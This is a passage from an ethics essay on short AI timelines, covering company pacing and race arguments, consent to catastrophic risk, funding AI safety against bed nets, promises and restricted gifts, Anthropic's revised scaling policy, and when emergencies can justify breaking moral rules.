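Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company can choose its pace, because no accident forced it to stop. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports Amodei as saying that the company put more staff on security and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues during the delay. But a delay of about six weeks doesn't show that a company could stop for years. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that by 19 November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released new models, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public.

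The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, supposes that six more generations of models will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days at most. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits would bring the delay close to the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

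A joint slowdown is harder. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026) warned in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies might struggle to agree. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

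In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He doesn't want the industry to police itself. If he is right, governments share responsibility for the deadline, since they could move it further than any one company could.

### The reply that a rival will take the lead

A company can answer that it doesn't really set its own deadline, because if it slows down, a less careful rival will build the same system and create the danger anyway.

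The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this argument in November, in an essay against "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that people at AI companies who believe the work is reckless should stop at once and warn the media and governments. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. Failing that, he would like the companies most concerned about safety to pause together. If neither happens, he wants careful companies to still have the option of building powerful AI as fast as they can, using their lead to make it safer, and releasing it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up.

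Whether a careful company would lower the overall risk of catastrophe by stopping depends on how its rival would react. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful company's system would carry a 10% risk and its rival's would carry 20%. If they race and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 15%. If the careful company stops and the rival carries on as before, the risk rises to 20%. But if the rival no longer feels rushed and takes enough extra time to cut its own risk to 12%, the overall risk falls to 12%.

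Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. The industry's history suggests that the argument also creates rivals. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI arose partly from distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI from distrust of OpenAI. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, complains that openly domineering people and thoughtful, worried ones end up with the same plan, which is to speed up because they are the good guys. One of these companies may be safer than the others, but its own confidence is poor evidence of that.

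A company also has options between racing and giving up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume the research if its rivals don't follow. The company would lose some of its lead but wouldn't permanently cede the future to a rival. Irving admits that it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, which companies aren't used to doing. His proposal answers the objection to a short pause better than the objection to a permanent one.

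Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its rivals do. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Alexander worries that stopping might not delay the catastrophe at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, instead regards building something that might kill everyone as wrong in itself. On that view, a company is like a hired killer who says his client would otherwise have hired someone else. The killer has a better defence if he took the job intending to miss, and Alexander's careful companies would claim to be doing something like that.

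Even if this defence justifies continuing to build, it doesn't explain why charities should pay for the safeguards. Two neighbours who drain a shared well may each be right that the other would have taken the water anyway, but the village can still charge them both for a new well.

### Risk without consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with two family members when a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver asks whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. An AI company that releases a dangerous system takes a similar gamble with 8 billion lives, without knowing the odds or asking the people it puts at risk. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but Häggström thinks the company has an even stronger duty of restraint than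 the driver.

Häggström accepts that some risk must be tolerable, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that if people accept 2% for one release, they will presumably accept it for the next one too, and humanity would have only a 49% chance of surviving 35 such releases. He also judges the current risk to be well above 10%, and reports that Amodei put it at 10 to 25% in 2023. If either estimate is right, the risk is at least five times Aaronson's limit, so that limit would not permit what the companies are doing.

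The strongest reply starts with a problem that Häggström himself raises. A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence. If everyone had to consent, one person could stop any project that affects a lot of people, including most of the technology that made societies rich. Waiting also affects people who never agreed to it, including the gravely ill, who have the most reason to want an early launch in Bostrom's model. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. So a lack of individual consent can't by itself show that companies should stop.

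This reply shows why individuals can't each have a veto, but it doesn't show that companies may decide for everyone. On many moral views, imposing a danger is harder to justify than failing to remove one. A delay leaves sick people with a danger they already face, whereas a failed launch kills people who would otherwise have lived. If people can't each decide for themselves, the usual solution is to decide together. Häggström asks for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Even then, voters in the United States couldn't consent on behalf of people in Congo.

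Consent also affects who should pay for AI safety. A family waiting for a bed net didn't agree to the AI race and owns no shares in the companies running it. If the board spends the net money on AI safety, the family goes without a net to help reduce a risk that other people chose to create.

### When those responsible do not pay

If a developer creates a danger and then refuses to fund safety research, the research is still just as useful, so an outsider who can pay for it still has a reason to.

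But an outsider's money may replace money that the company would have spent. If more than 54% of the fast grant's benefit would have happened without the board, the grant saves fewer than 20,000 additional lives and the nets are better. The board can reduce this problem by paying for work that a company won't fund or shouldn't control, such as independent checks on whether it follows its own safety rules. It can also publicly ask the company to repay the cost.

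A government has better options because it can make the company pay, for example by taxing the training of very large AI systems or requiring developers to buy insurance before they start. A minister who can do this has little excuse for closing rural clinics to fund an AI safety institute. If the tax will take two years to pass and the research can't wait, she can borrow the money now and repay the loan from the tax.

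In all these cases, urgency changes the order in which people act, but it doesn't cancel what the developers owe. People shouldn't delay dealing with the danger to argue about who will pay. They can act first and bill the developers later, provided there will still be an opportunity to do so.

If an AI system kills everyone, no court will be left to make the company pay, so a promise to settle the costs afterwards is worthless in the case that the safety money was meant to prevent. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company from taking that risk. Amodei, who wants to keep existing liability law, agrees that it isn't enough without regulation. Liability works better for smaller disasters, because the victims and the company still exist afterwards. If the transition to advanced AI goes well, developers may be rich enough to repay every charity that helped fund safety work,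 but some of the children who need malaria nets now will have died by then.

Short timelines are therefore a reason to collect from developers sooner. Someone confident that AI will transform the world by 2030 shouldn't accept a promise to pay in 2035. A government that believes the forecast could require each developer to pay into a safety fund before training its next system. If the board has to advance the money itself, it should press the company to repay it within the year, while the same families can still use the nets.

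## Promises, special obligations and moral constraints

A teacher has promised to drive her neighbour to the airport. On the way to his house she finds an old man who has collapsed on the pavement, and she stays with him until an ambulance comes. The neighbour misses his flight. The teacher did the right thing, but her promise still counted, so she owes the neighbour an explanation and perhaps some help with the cost of a new ticket.

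In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross argued that several duties can apply at once, including duties to keep promises, repair past wrongs, return kindness, help people and avoid harming them. He thought no formula ranks these duties, so people have to judge which is weightiest in each case. He also thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel some regret, though not shame, and should make it up to the other person somehow.

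Ross also denied that a slightly better result justifies breaking a promise. If keeping your word to one person would do 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would do 1,001 units of good for someone else, he thought you should keep it, and that only a much bigger difference would change that. Suppose a foundation has pledged another year of salaries to rural clinics, and the salaries do as much good per dollar as nets. Moving the money to the best AI grant would do about 1.7 times as much good under the old forecast and 2.2 times as much under the new one. Ross doesn't say how much more good would justify breaking a promise, so two of his followers could disagree about whether the new forecast matters.

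Some duties lapse when circumstances change, while others bind you until a particular person releases you. A near deadline can therefore end a duty of the first kind without affecting one of the second.

### Money that donors gave for something else

Suppose the board also holds $10 million that donors gave specifically for bed nets. The money would save 2,000 lives if spent on nets, or an expected 4,360 if added to the fast grant, assuming the grant's effect grows in proportion to its size.

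Lawyers call this a restricted gift, and in many countries a charity must legally respect the donor's restriction. Thinking highly of AI research doesn't entitle the board to use the money for it, just as a lawyer who finds an excellent famine charity may not send it her client's deposit.

Courts in England and the United States can redirect a restricted gift to a similar purpose if its original purpose fails, as would happen to a gift for bed nets if a vaccine ended malaria. AI could also make the purpose of a few gifts fail, such as an endowment that trains medical translators for the 2040s. But for bed nets, the forecast makes another use of the money more attractive without making the original use impossible.

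The board can ask the donors to release it, and a short deadline is a good reason to write to them this week. Some may refuse, and some may have died. The wording of a gift also matters. A donor who gave "to prevent deaths from infectious disease" might be content for the board to fund work against AI-assisted pandemics, but nobody could read "for bed nets" that way.

A treasurer might suggest spending the donors' $10 million on nets while moving $10 million of the board's own money from nets to AI. If the donors knew that the board reviews its own spending every year, they have little reason to complain. But if the appeal told them that their gifts would buy *extra* nets, the board has misled them.

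### A pledge to the world's poor

Maria announces at 25 that she will give a tenth of her income to people in extreme poverty for the rest of her career. At 32 she becomes convinced that transformative AI is a few years away, and she wants to give the money to AI safety.

It is hard to say whom she would wrong by breaking her pledge. No poor household accepted her promise or made plans around it, so nobody can release her from it either. Her pledge is more like a vow or a resolution, which people may reconsider for good reasons. She should still be slower to abandon it than an ordinary plan, since part of its purpose was to keep her giving when something more exciting came along. If friends took the pledge because she did, she also owes them an explanation.

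Maria's position is different if she promised a clinic that she would pay a nurse for three years, and the clinic hired one. The clinic can release her from that promise, but she can't release herself just because her beliefs about AI have changed. The nurse still has to pay rent, however soon Maria expects advanced AI. If Maria decides that AI safety is so important that she must break the promise anyway, she should at least give enough notice and money for the nurse to find another job.

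Short timelines could also be a reason to pay the clinic sooner. If Maria expects her income or the clinic's work to be unrecognisable by 2030, she can send the money for all three years now. She can also keep her original pledge in full and give to AI safety from the other nine-tenths of her income.

### A father asked to give up everything

Tomas is a software engineer with a six-year-old daughter. Friends at an AI safety organisation urge him to move abroad without her, work every evening and weekend, and donate his savings of $50,000, because they think there are only a few years left.

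His duty to his daughter doesn't come from a promise, and she is too young to release him from it. Even if she says, "Go, Daddy," he still has to decide whether going would be good for her. An elderly father can release the grown daughter who looks after him by sincerely telling her to take the job.

Still, if the work really needed Tomas, and his daughter could stay with a grandmother who adored her, a year away might be permissible and even admirable. He would owe her a great deal when he came back. But the organisation can probably hire another engineer, and nobody can replace him as her father. He also can't get back the year when she is seven, and if his friends are right about AI, these may be the last ordinary years the family has.

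His friends may reply that AI threatens his daughter as well, so he should go for her sake. Under the adviser's forecast, the fast grant lowers each person's risk of death by about 5.5 in a million. If a donation's effect is proportional to its size, Tomas's $50,000 would lower his daughter's risk by less than three in a billion. His work would have to achieve nearly a fifth of what the whole $100 million achieves to lower her risk by even one in a million. So the case for going depends almost entirely on the benefit to the other 8 billion people, and on whether he may care more about her than about them.

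Most people think he may. It is less obvious whether anyone may favour one group of strangers over another.

### Ukrainians and the distant future

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener considers how the United States should choose between helping Ukrainians under Russian attack and spending more on AI safety. Under the strongest form of longtermism, the interests of 43 million Ukrainians hardly affect the answer. If humanity survives, a septillion people (a million billion billion) might live in the future, so even a one in a billion chance of affecting them affects a quadrillion people in expectation. Riedener grants most of this reasoning for the sake of argument, denying only that we should care as much about people in the very distant future as about people alive now.

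Riedener doesn't think distance in time alone is a reason to care less about far-future people. If the universe were to freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, you would still have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for "tomorrow". He also doesn't think ties of kinship, friendship or gratitude are enough to justify caring less about far-future people. These ties give us reasons to do more for some people than for strangers, but we should care a lot about strangers too, and the interests of a quadrillion strangers would outweigh almost anything. Riedener therefore looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive today.

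One of Riedener's arguments is about authenticity. Leah teaches Zen, although meditation bores her and she doesn't really understand the philosophy. Riedener thinks something is wrong with her life because she devotes it to a practice whose value she doesn't appreciate. People who work to benefit those living in a million years are in a similar position. Our descendants may enjoy kinds of art and friendship that we can't imagine, so we can only want their lives to go well in the abstract. But we know what a Ukrainian family loses when a shell destroys its home.

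Another consideration is meaning. Suppose Egan donates sperm, and Djamila devotedly raises the child, Imani, who has a happy life. Even if Egan could have predicted this, Imani's life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to his, because Imani's friendships and her passion for the accordion reflect Djamila's care and character. Anyone who helps far-future people is like Egan but much further removed, since thousands of years of other causes will shape how those people live.

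An impartialist, who thinks that everyone's interests count equally, may find this self-indulgent, because people who need help don't care whether their benefactor finds the work meaningful. Riedener answers that morality can't require us to ignore authenticity and meaning completely, so we have at least a prerogative to act on them. He also says that acting on them needn't be selfish. He describes Kaya, an Eritrean politician with a gift for improving schools, who could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating to improve Chinese factory farms. She may stay in politics because she cares about Eritrean girls, without thinking of her own fulfilment.

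The impartialist's better reply appeals to numbers. Even if a distant person counts for only 1/100,000 as much as a Ukrainian, a quadrillion distant people count for as much as 10 billion Ukrainians. Riedener responds that no number of distant people could require us to decide *everything* by their interests, because our lives would then lose touch with anything we can appreciate or directly influence. But he accepts that we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

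This response allows some help to Ukraine but doesn't settle how much. It also suits individuals better than governments. The United States doesn't have a life that could be inauthentic, so Riedener would have to explain why its budget should depend on what makes a person's life meaningful. Pain is also a difficult case for him, because we understand what is bad about agony even if we know nothing else about the people who might suffer it in a million years.

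Short timelines greatly weaken the argument as an objection to spending on AI safety, because the people at risk would be our contemporaries, and a safety researcher can appreciate the value of their lives as well as an aid worker can. Riedener himself says that a fairly direct way to save quadrillions of our contemporaries would outweigh almost everything else. But the fast grant is far smaller in scale and much less direct.

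His argument is more useful against a board that adds a quadrillion future people to its calculation and decides that the children who need nets no longer matter. If he is right, no number of future people can make those children stop mattering. Future people may still count for something, but the board must also take seriously the comparison between 43,600 expected lives and 20,000.

### A campaigner who exaggerates

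Nadia raises money for an AI safety charity. She thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2030. In her draft appeal, she tells readers that experts agree it will, because she has noticed that confident letters bring in twice as much.

Her duty not to deceive donors is a constraint, not a claim on the charity's budget like the nurse's salary, so comparing the good that different grants would do can't show that honesty should come second. Threshold deontology allows constraints to yield in extreme cases, but one more fundraising letter is nowhere near an extreme case. The donors can't release her from the duty either, because they would have to know about the deception to agree to it, and then it wouldn't deceive them.

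Suppose Nadia's letter leads the board to raise its probability of short timelines from 0.3 to 0.6, and the board therefore chooses the fast grant. If 0.3 was right, the slow grant would have saved an expected 33,600 lives and the fast grant only 28,000, so Nadia has set back her own cause by 5,600 expected lives. Anyone who defends the five-step argument needs accurate forecasts, because the argument leads to bad decisions without them.

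She can also mislead people without writing anything false, for example by quoting only the earliest forecast she can find or leaving out the conditions attached to it. If she realises that an earlier letter misled people, she should correct it and offer them their money back, even if the charity spent the money well.

Nadia can still write that a 30% chance of something this dangerous is alarming and that she is frightened for her children. But short timelines may make lying more tempting. Most charities have a selfish reason to be honest, since donors who discover a lie stop giving. If Nadia expects the crucial years to be over by 2030, she has less reason to worry about the charity's reputation in 2035.

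### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have made promises too. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing the training of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. A footnote on measuring danger added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to be dangerous. Anthropic (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

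Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to a TIME report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) largely confirms that report. Anthropic lists some precautions that it will take whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against the misuse of AI to make chemical and biological weapons. It recommends stricter precautions for the whole industry, but declines to commit to following them on its own.

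Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. If it has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It promises no delay if several careless companies are racing. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that does not oblige it to pause.

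Anthropic's main reason is a version of the argument about careless rivals. It thinks that if one company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that parts of the old one had not worked as it hoped. It had expected clear signs of danger to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the signs were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models appear before such trials finish. Governments acted slowly. One company might also be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone, since RAND had described security against the most capable state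 hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, object that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, whereas a report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies taking it will attract far less attention. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own. If the real problem is that no company can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

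But they are fairly favourable overall. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use an escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and explain why. They prefer the last, because it is better to be honest than to keep a commitment the company won't honour. Irving's proposal for a short pause suggests another option. Anthropic could have promised to stop for, say, three months and to resume if its rivals didn't stop too.

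The escape clause changed over time, as Williams and Freund describe:

| Version | When Anthropic could relax its precautions because of a rival |
|---|---|
| First (2023) | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop |
| Second (2024) | When a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
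| Third (2026) | No escape clause is needed, because the stricter precautions are no longer unilateral promises |

A surgeon who promises to come to her son's concert knows that an emergency might keep her at the hospital. Her promise is still worth having, because emergencies are rare, and if one happens she will owe him an apology and a treat. If she instead promises to come unless the hospital is busy, and it is busy every night, she can miss every concert without breaking her word, and her son gains nothing from the promise.

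Anthropic's first escape clause resembles the surgeon's emergency. The second is closer to the busy hospital, although Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act if it used the clause. Companies are tempted to skip safety work mainly because of competition, so a pledge to pause that lapses whenever competitors speed up fails just when people need it. A company with no rivals could pause without losing much and would hardly need to promise.

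Conditional promises can still be useful. Two countries that each promise to disarm if the other does may both end up safer. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors works in a similar way, but it doesn't protect against a race among careless ones, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it changed its pledge to pause before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. That is better than abandoning the pledge during a crisis. But a reader of the earlier versions would have expected Anthropic to revise the details of its safeguards, not to remove the promise to pause. An engineer who joined the company in 2024 because of that promise has a reasonable complaint, and Williams and Freund report that some people have lost trust in the company's commitments.

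Anthropic also can't say that the promise lapsed because competition was unforeseen, since even the first version had a clause about reckless rivals. Its best defence is that the promise still had force but other reasons outweighed it. On Ross's view, it would then owe something to the people who relied on the promise. It has given them an explanation, and it now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund think these reports partly make up for the lost pledge, but they point out that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. They suggest it could also commit to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, which it could do without waiting for any competitor.

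## When an emergency suspends ordinary rules

Anthropic's first pledge to pause made an exception for an extreme emergency, and most moral codes allow similar exceptions. An ambulance driver may go through a red light when his patient has stopped breathing, but not on his way home.

If short timelines amount to an emergency, the board might be able to defend breaking a pledge more simply than by comparing expected lives. Ethicists recognise several kinds of emergency, which permit very different things.

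### Britain in 1940

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) defends the rule that soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians, but allows an exception in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of a whole people. Even then, nobody may attack civilians while other ways of fighting and winning remain.

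Walzer's example is Britain from the summer of 1940, after the defeat of France, to the summer of 1942. Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and bombers were Britain's only means of striking Germany. They could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that just a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Cities were therefore almost the only targets they could hit. Walzer thinks Britain's leaders could justifiably bomb cities if Germany's defeat would otherwise have become much less likely. But he insists that they would still have been killing innocent people and would have had to bear the guilt.

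By July 1942, Churchill acknowledged that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other possibilities. The raids continued for almost three more years and killed most of their civilian victims after the emergency had passed. Defenders of the later raids said the bombing would shorten the war and save lives overall, but Walzer thinks this would not justify killing civilians.

Walzer also criticises Churchill for declaring an emergency too early. In the quiet first months of the war, Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" to argue for laying mines in neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's iron ore. Britain laid the mines in April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war.

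Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, rejects any exception for supreme emergencies. He thinks Britain never had to choose between bombing cities and accepting defeat. Its air force leaders had favoured attacking civilian morale since 1918, so they unsurprisingly offered politicians few other plans. In the early 1930s, the officer John Slessor had proposed using aircraft against an enemy's supply lines, which American bombers later did with great effect before D-Day. The city raids also failed to cripple German industry, which produced more than three times as much in July 1944 as in February 1942. Bellamy adds that anyone can plead an emergency. Serbs in the Bosnian war, for example, could have claimed that defeat would lead to the massacre of their own people.

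Other philosophers would keep some version of the exception. Lund's *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011) defends Walzer's version as tightly limited. Primoratz proposes a much stricter one, under which deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong.

### Ventilators and the Sabbath

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2020) proposed four values for deciding who should get one: doing the most good, treating people equally, favouring those who can help others, and giving priority to the worst off. They gave the most weight to saving lives and years of life. A doctor might therefore give the last ventilator to a patient who would probably recover with it rather than to one who arrived first.

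Equal treatment still shaped their recommendations. If two patients have similar chances, a lottery should decide between them, because first come, first served favours people who live near the hospital. Nurses may get priority because they can treat others once they recover, but patients may not get priority for being rich. Doctors should apply the same rules to a patient with heart failure as to one with Covid-19.

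So even an emergency that everyone accepts limits equality without abolishing it. Patients lose their usual access to a ventilator but keep their claim to equal consideration, and a shortage of ventilators is no reason to deny anyone painkillers. The board would follow this pattern if it asked the same questions about AI grants and nets, such as how many lives each would save and how good the evidence is, but not if it declared an AI emergency and stopped asking them about AI.

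Jewish law has a more generous exception, under which saving a life overrides the ban on Sabbath work. If someone might be under a collapsed building, people must dig, even if they don't know whether the person is still alive. They needn't ask a rabbi first. The exception covers almost every religious duty, but it doesn't permit murder. If a tyrant orders a man to kill someone or be killed, the man must refuse, because his own life is worth no more than the victim's.

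Rabbis have also asked how close the danger must be. In the eighteenth century, Ezekiel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague, was asked whether doctors could dissect the body of a man in London who had died after a bladder stone operation, to learn how to treat later patients. Landau said no, because there was no such patient in front of them. If possible future patients were enough, he argued, doctors could prepare medicines every Sabbath in case somebody fell ill. Some later rabbis accepted a less immediate danger when an epidemic was approaching.

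The more seriously an act wrongs people, the stronger the emergency must be to permit it. Jewish law lets people break the Sabbath if they might save a life, whereas Walzer demands far more before anyone bombs a city. This difference makes sense because digging through rubble for survivors on the Sabbath wrongs nobody.

### Whether short timelines qualify

These cases suggest seven conditions for suspending a rule in an emergency:

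1. The harm would be grave.
2. It is imminent.
3. Breaking the rule is necessary, because nothing more acceptable would do.
4. Breaking the rule is likely to work.
5. The breach is in proportion to the harm it would prevent, and no larger than it has to be.
6. The exception has an end.
7. Someone accountable declares the emergency.

Suppose the board has pledged its whole $100 million to rural clinics and wants to break the pledge to pay for the fast grant.

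An AI catastrophe that killed 8 billion people would be graver than anything in Walzer's book. But short timelines mean only that AI will arrive soon. If it arrives in 2028 and goes well, nobody will have needed rescuing. Suppose the board puts the chance of short timelines at 60%, as it does under the adviser's forecast, and thinks AI would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance that timelines are short and AI kills everyone is 6%, which is easily enough to justify some emergency measures. A doctor who thought her patient had a 6% chance of meningitis would start antibiotics at once, but she would not take a ventilator away from someone else.

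A catastrophe in 2029 may not count as imminent, since Walzer requires a danger that is already present and Landau wanted the patient in the room. Defenders of an AI emergency can answer that the test should be how soon the last chance to act comes, just as the captain of a loaded oil tanker has to turn miles before the rocks. If a company builds an automated AI researcher in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think likely, and preventive work achieves little after that, the board may have only months. This is a good answer, but it relies on the earliest forecasts and on a cut-off for useful spending that MacAskill rejects.

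Necessity is harder to show, because the board could still turn to another funder or ask the clinics to release it. Money may not even be scarce enough to need rationing, since Forethought expects safety funders to have more than they can spend well if AI arrives very soon. Experienced researchers would be scarce in that case, so a university would have a better case for releasing one from a term's teaching than the board has for taking the clinics' money. Bellamy's history of the air force also gives the board reason to be suspicious if the emergency seems to require exactly what its members already wanted to do.

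The measure must also be likely to work. Walzer imagined raids that would greatly change the chance of defeating Hitler. The fast grant's chance of averting a catastrophe is only about 5.5 in a million. If governments agreed to a treaty to slow AI development, and it cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it would achieve as much as about 9,000 fast grants. So governments have a much better emergency argument for restricting what AI companies may build than the board has for breaking its promise to some nurses.

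Even if the board met the other conditions, proportion would limit how much it could take. If safety researchers could use only $10 million before companies release their next systems, the board could not justify withdrawing $100 million. It should also look for a milder breach, such as paying for the clinics' new equipment six months late while paying the nurses on time.

Walzer describes a weapons programme that continued after the emergency that prompted it had ended. Scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. In November 1944, they learned that the Germans had made little progress. The programme continued anyway, and the United States used the bombs against Japan, which in Walzer's view had never posed such a threat.

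An AI emergency could end with a safe transition or a treaty that stops the race. But forecasters could also keep predicting later dates, and a board that renewed its emergency each time would have a policy of breaking promises. In a paper on American drone strikes, Parrish thinks the idea of "dirty hands", or doing wrong to prevent something worse, fits an emergency that forces someone to break a moral rule, but not a policy that routinely breaks one. The board could avoid such a policy by letting its emergency measures lapse after six months unless it has new evidence for renewing them.

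It also matters who declares the emergency. Someone digging through rubble on the Sabbath can decide for herself, since her neighbours can also see the collapsed building. Emanuel and colleagues wanted hospitals to consider using triage officers, so that bedside doctors didn't have to ration care alone. The British public couldn't judge Britain's wartime bombing for itself. As late as 1944, according to surveys Walzer cites, an overwhelming majority of Britons believed the raids were aimed only at military targets.

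The board's defenders might say that governments have been slow to act on AI and somebody has to go first. That is a reason for the board to act quickly with money it is free to spend. But if the board declared an emergency to escape its own pledge, it would be judging whether its own excuse was valid. It could at least publish its reasons and let an independent arbitrator hear the clinics' objections.

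Short timelines can therefore justify suspending minor rules much more easily than serious duties. The board could reasonably cut a four-month grant review to two weeks, since this wrongs nobody and even a fair chance that advanced AI will arrive early makes speed valuable. To justify breaking a pledge that nurses depend on, the board would need much better evidence than it has that doing so is necessary and likely to succeed.

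### How long it lasts and what anyone knows how to do

Some people have put parts of their lives on hold because they regard AI risk as an emergency. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, offers them two principles in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022).

Whether an emergency justifies suspending ordinary rules depends partly on how long it will last. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, running up credit card debt or calling in favours, but this leaves them with less to draw on later. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to stay up all night, while someone with a year will do better to keep sleeping normally.

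The other principle is that it matters how well people know what to do. If you will certainly lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, it may make sense to work long hours at a mind-numbing job. If you don't know what would solve the problem, you should mostly protect your health, friendships, skills and curiosity, because any of them may turn out to be what you need.

Salamon wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period for AI came within a couple of years, or more than thirty years later. She thought people had a poor idea of how to make AI safe, and this influenced her more than the uncertain date did. She advised them to do the obvious useful work but not to burn themselves out or give up hobbies, romance and children for it. She suspected that even over five years, many of those exhausting themselves might contribute at least as much by building general abilities.

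Organisations can also meet present needs at the expense of later ones, but even an AI timeline that forecasters consider short is a long time to run on emergency measures. A hospital can cancel routine operations for three weeks during an epidemic, but cancelling them for three years creates a second crisis. A foundation can skip staff training for a month and catch up later. If it runs down its reserves, loses its experienced staff and breaks its word to its partners, it may be of little use to anyone in 2029, including people who work on AI safety.

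The choice also depends on how confident the board is in the safety methods that the fast grant would test. Suppose the fast grant saves the expected 43,600 lives if those methods are the right ones, and none if they aren't. If the board is only 50% confident in them, the expected number falls to 21,800. The slow grant still saves 26,400, assuming its trainees can learn whatever methods turn out to work. So the board could accept the adviser's forecast in full and still choose the slow grant.

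Salamon bases her advice partly on her own experience and on watching people burn out, and she warns that some of her opinions are hard to justify. Researchers may also have a better idea of what to do than they had in 2022. They presumably do if Amodei is right about how much safety work could now achieve, and Salamon's principles would then permit larger sacrifices. Her principles would still favour reversible sacrifices, because nobody knows how long the emergency will last.

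Salamon also notes that an emergency can act as a wake-up call. A brush with death sometimes leads people to drop habits they never really valued. A foundation that hears the adviser's forecast might likewise notice that it has funded the same gala dinner for twenty years for no good reason. It could cancel the dinner without making an emergency exception to any rule.

### Urgency as an excuse

Kyle Whyte, an Indigenous philosopher at the University of Michigan, is much more suspicious of appeals to emergency. In *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2020), he argues that people who take land or freedom from others have often said that a crisis left them no choice.

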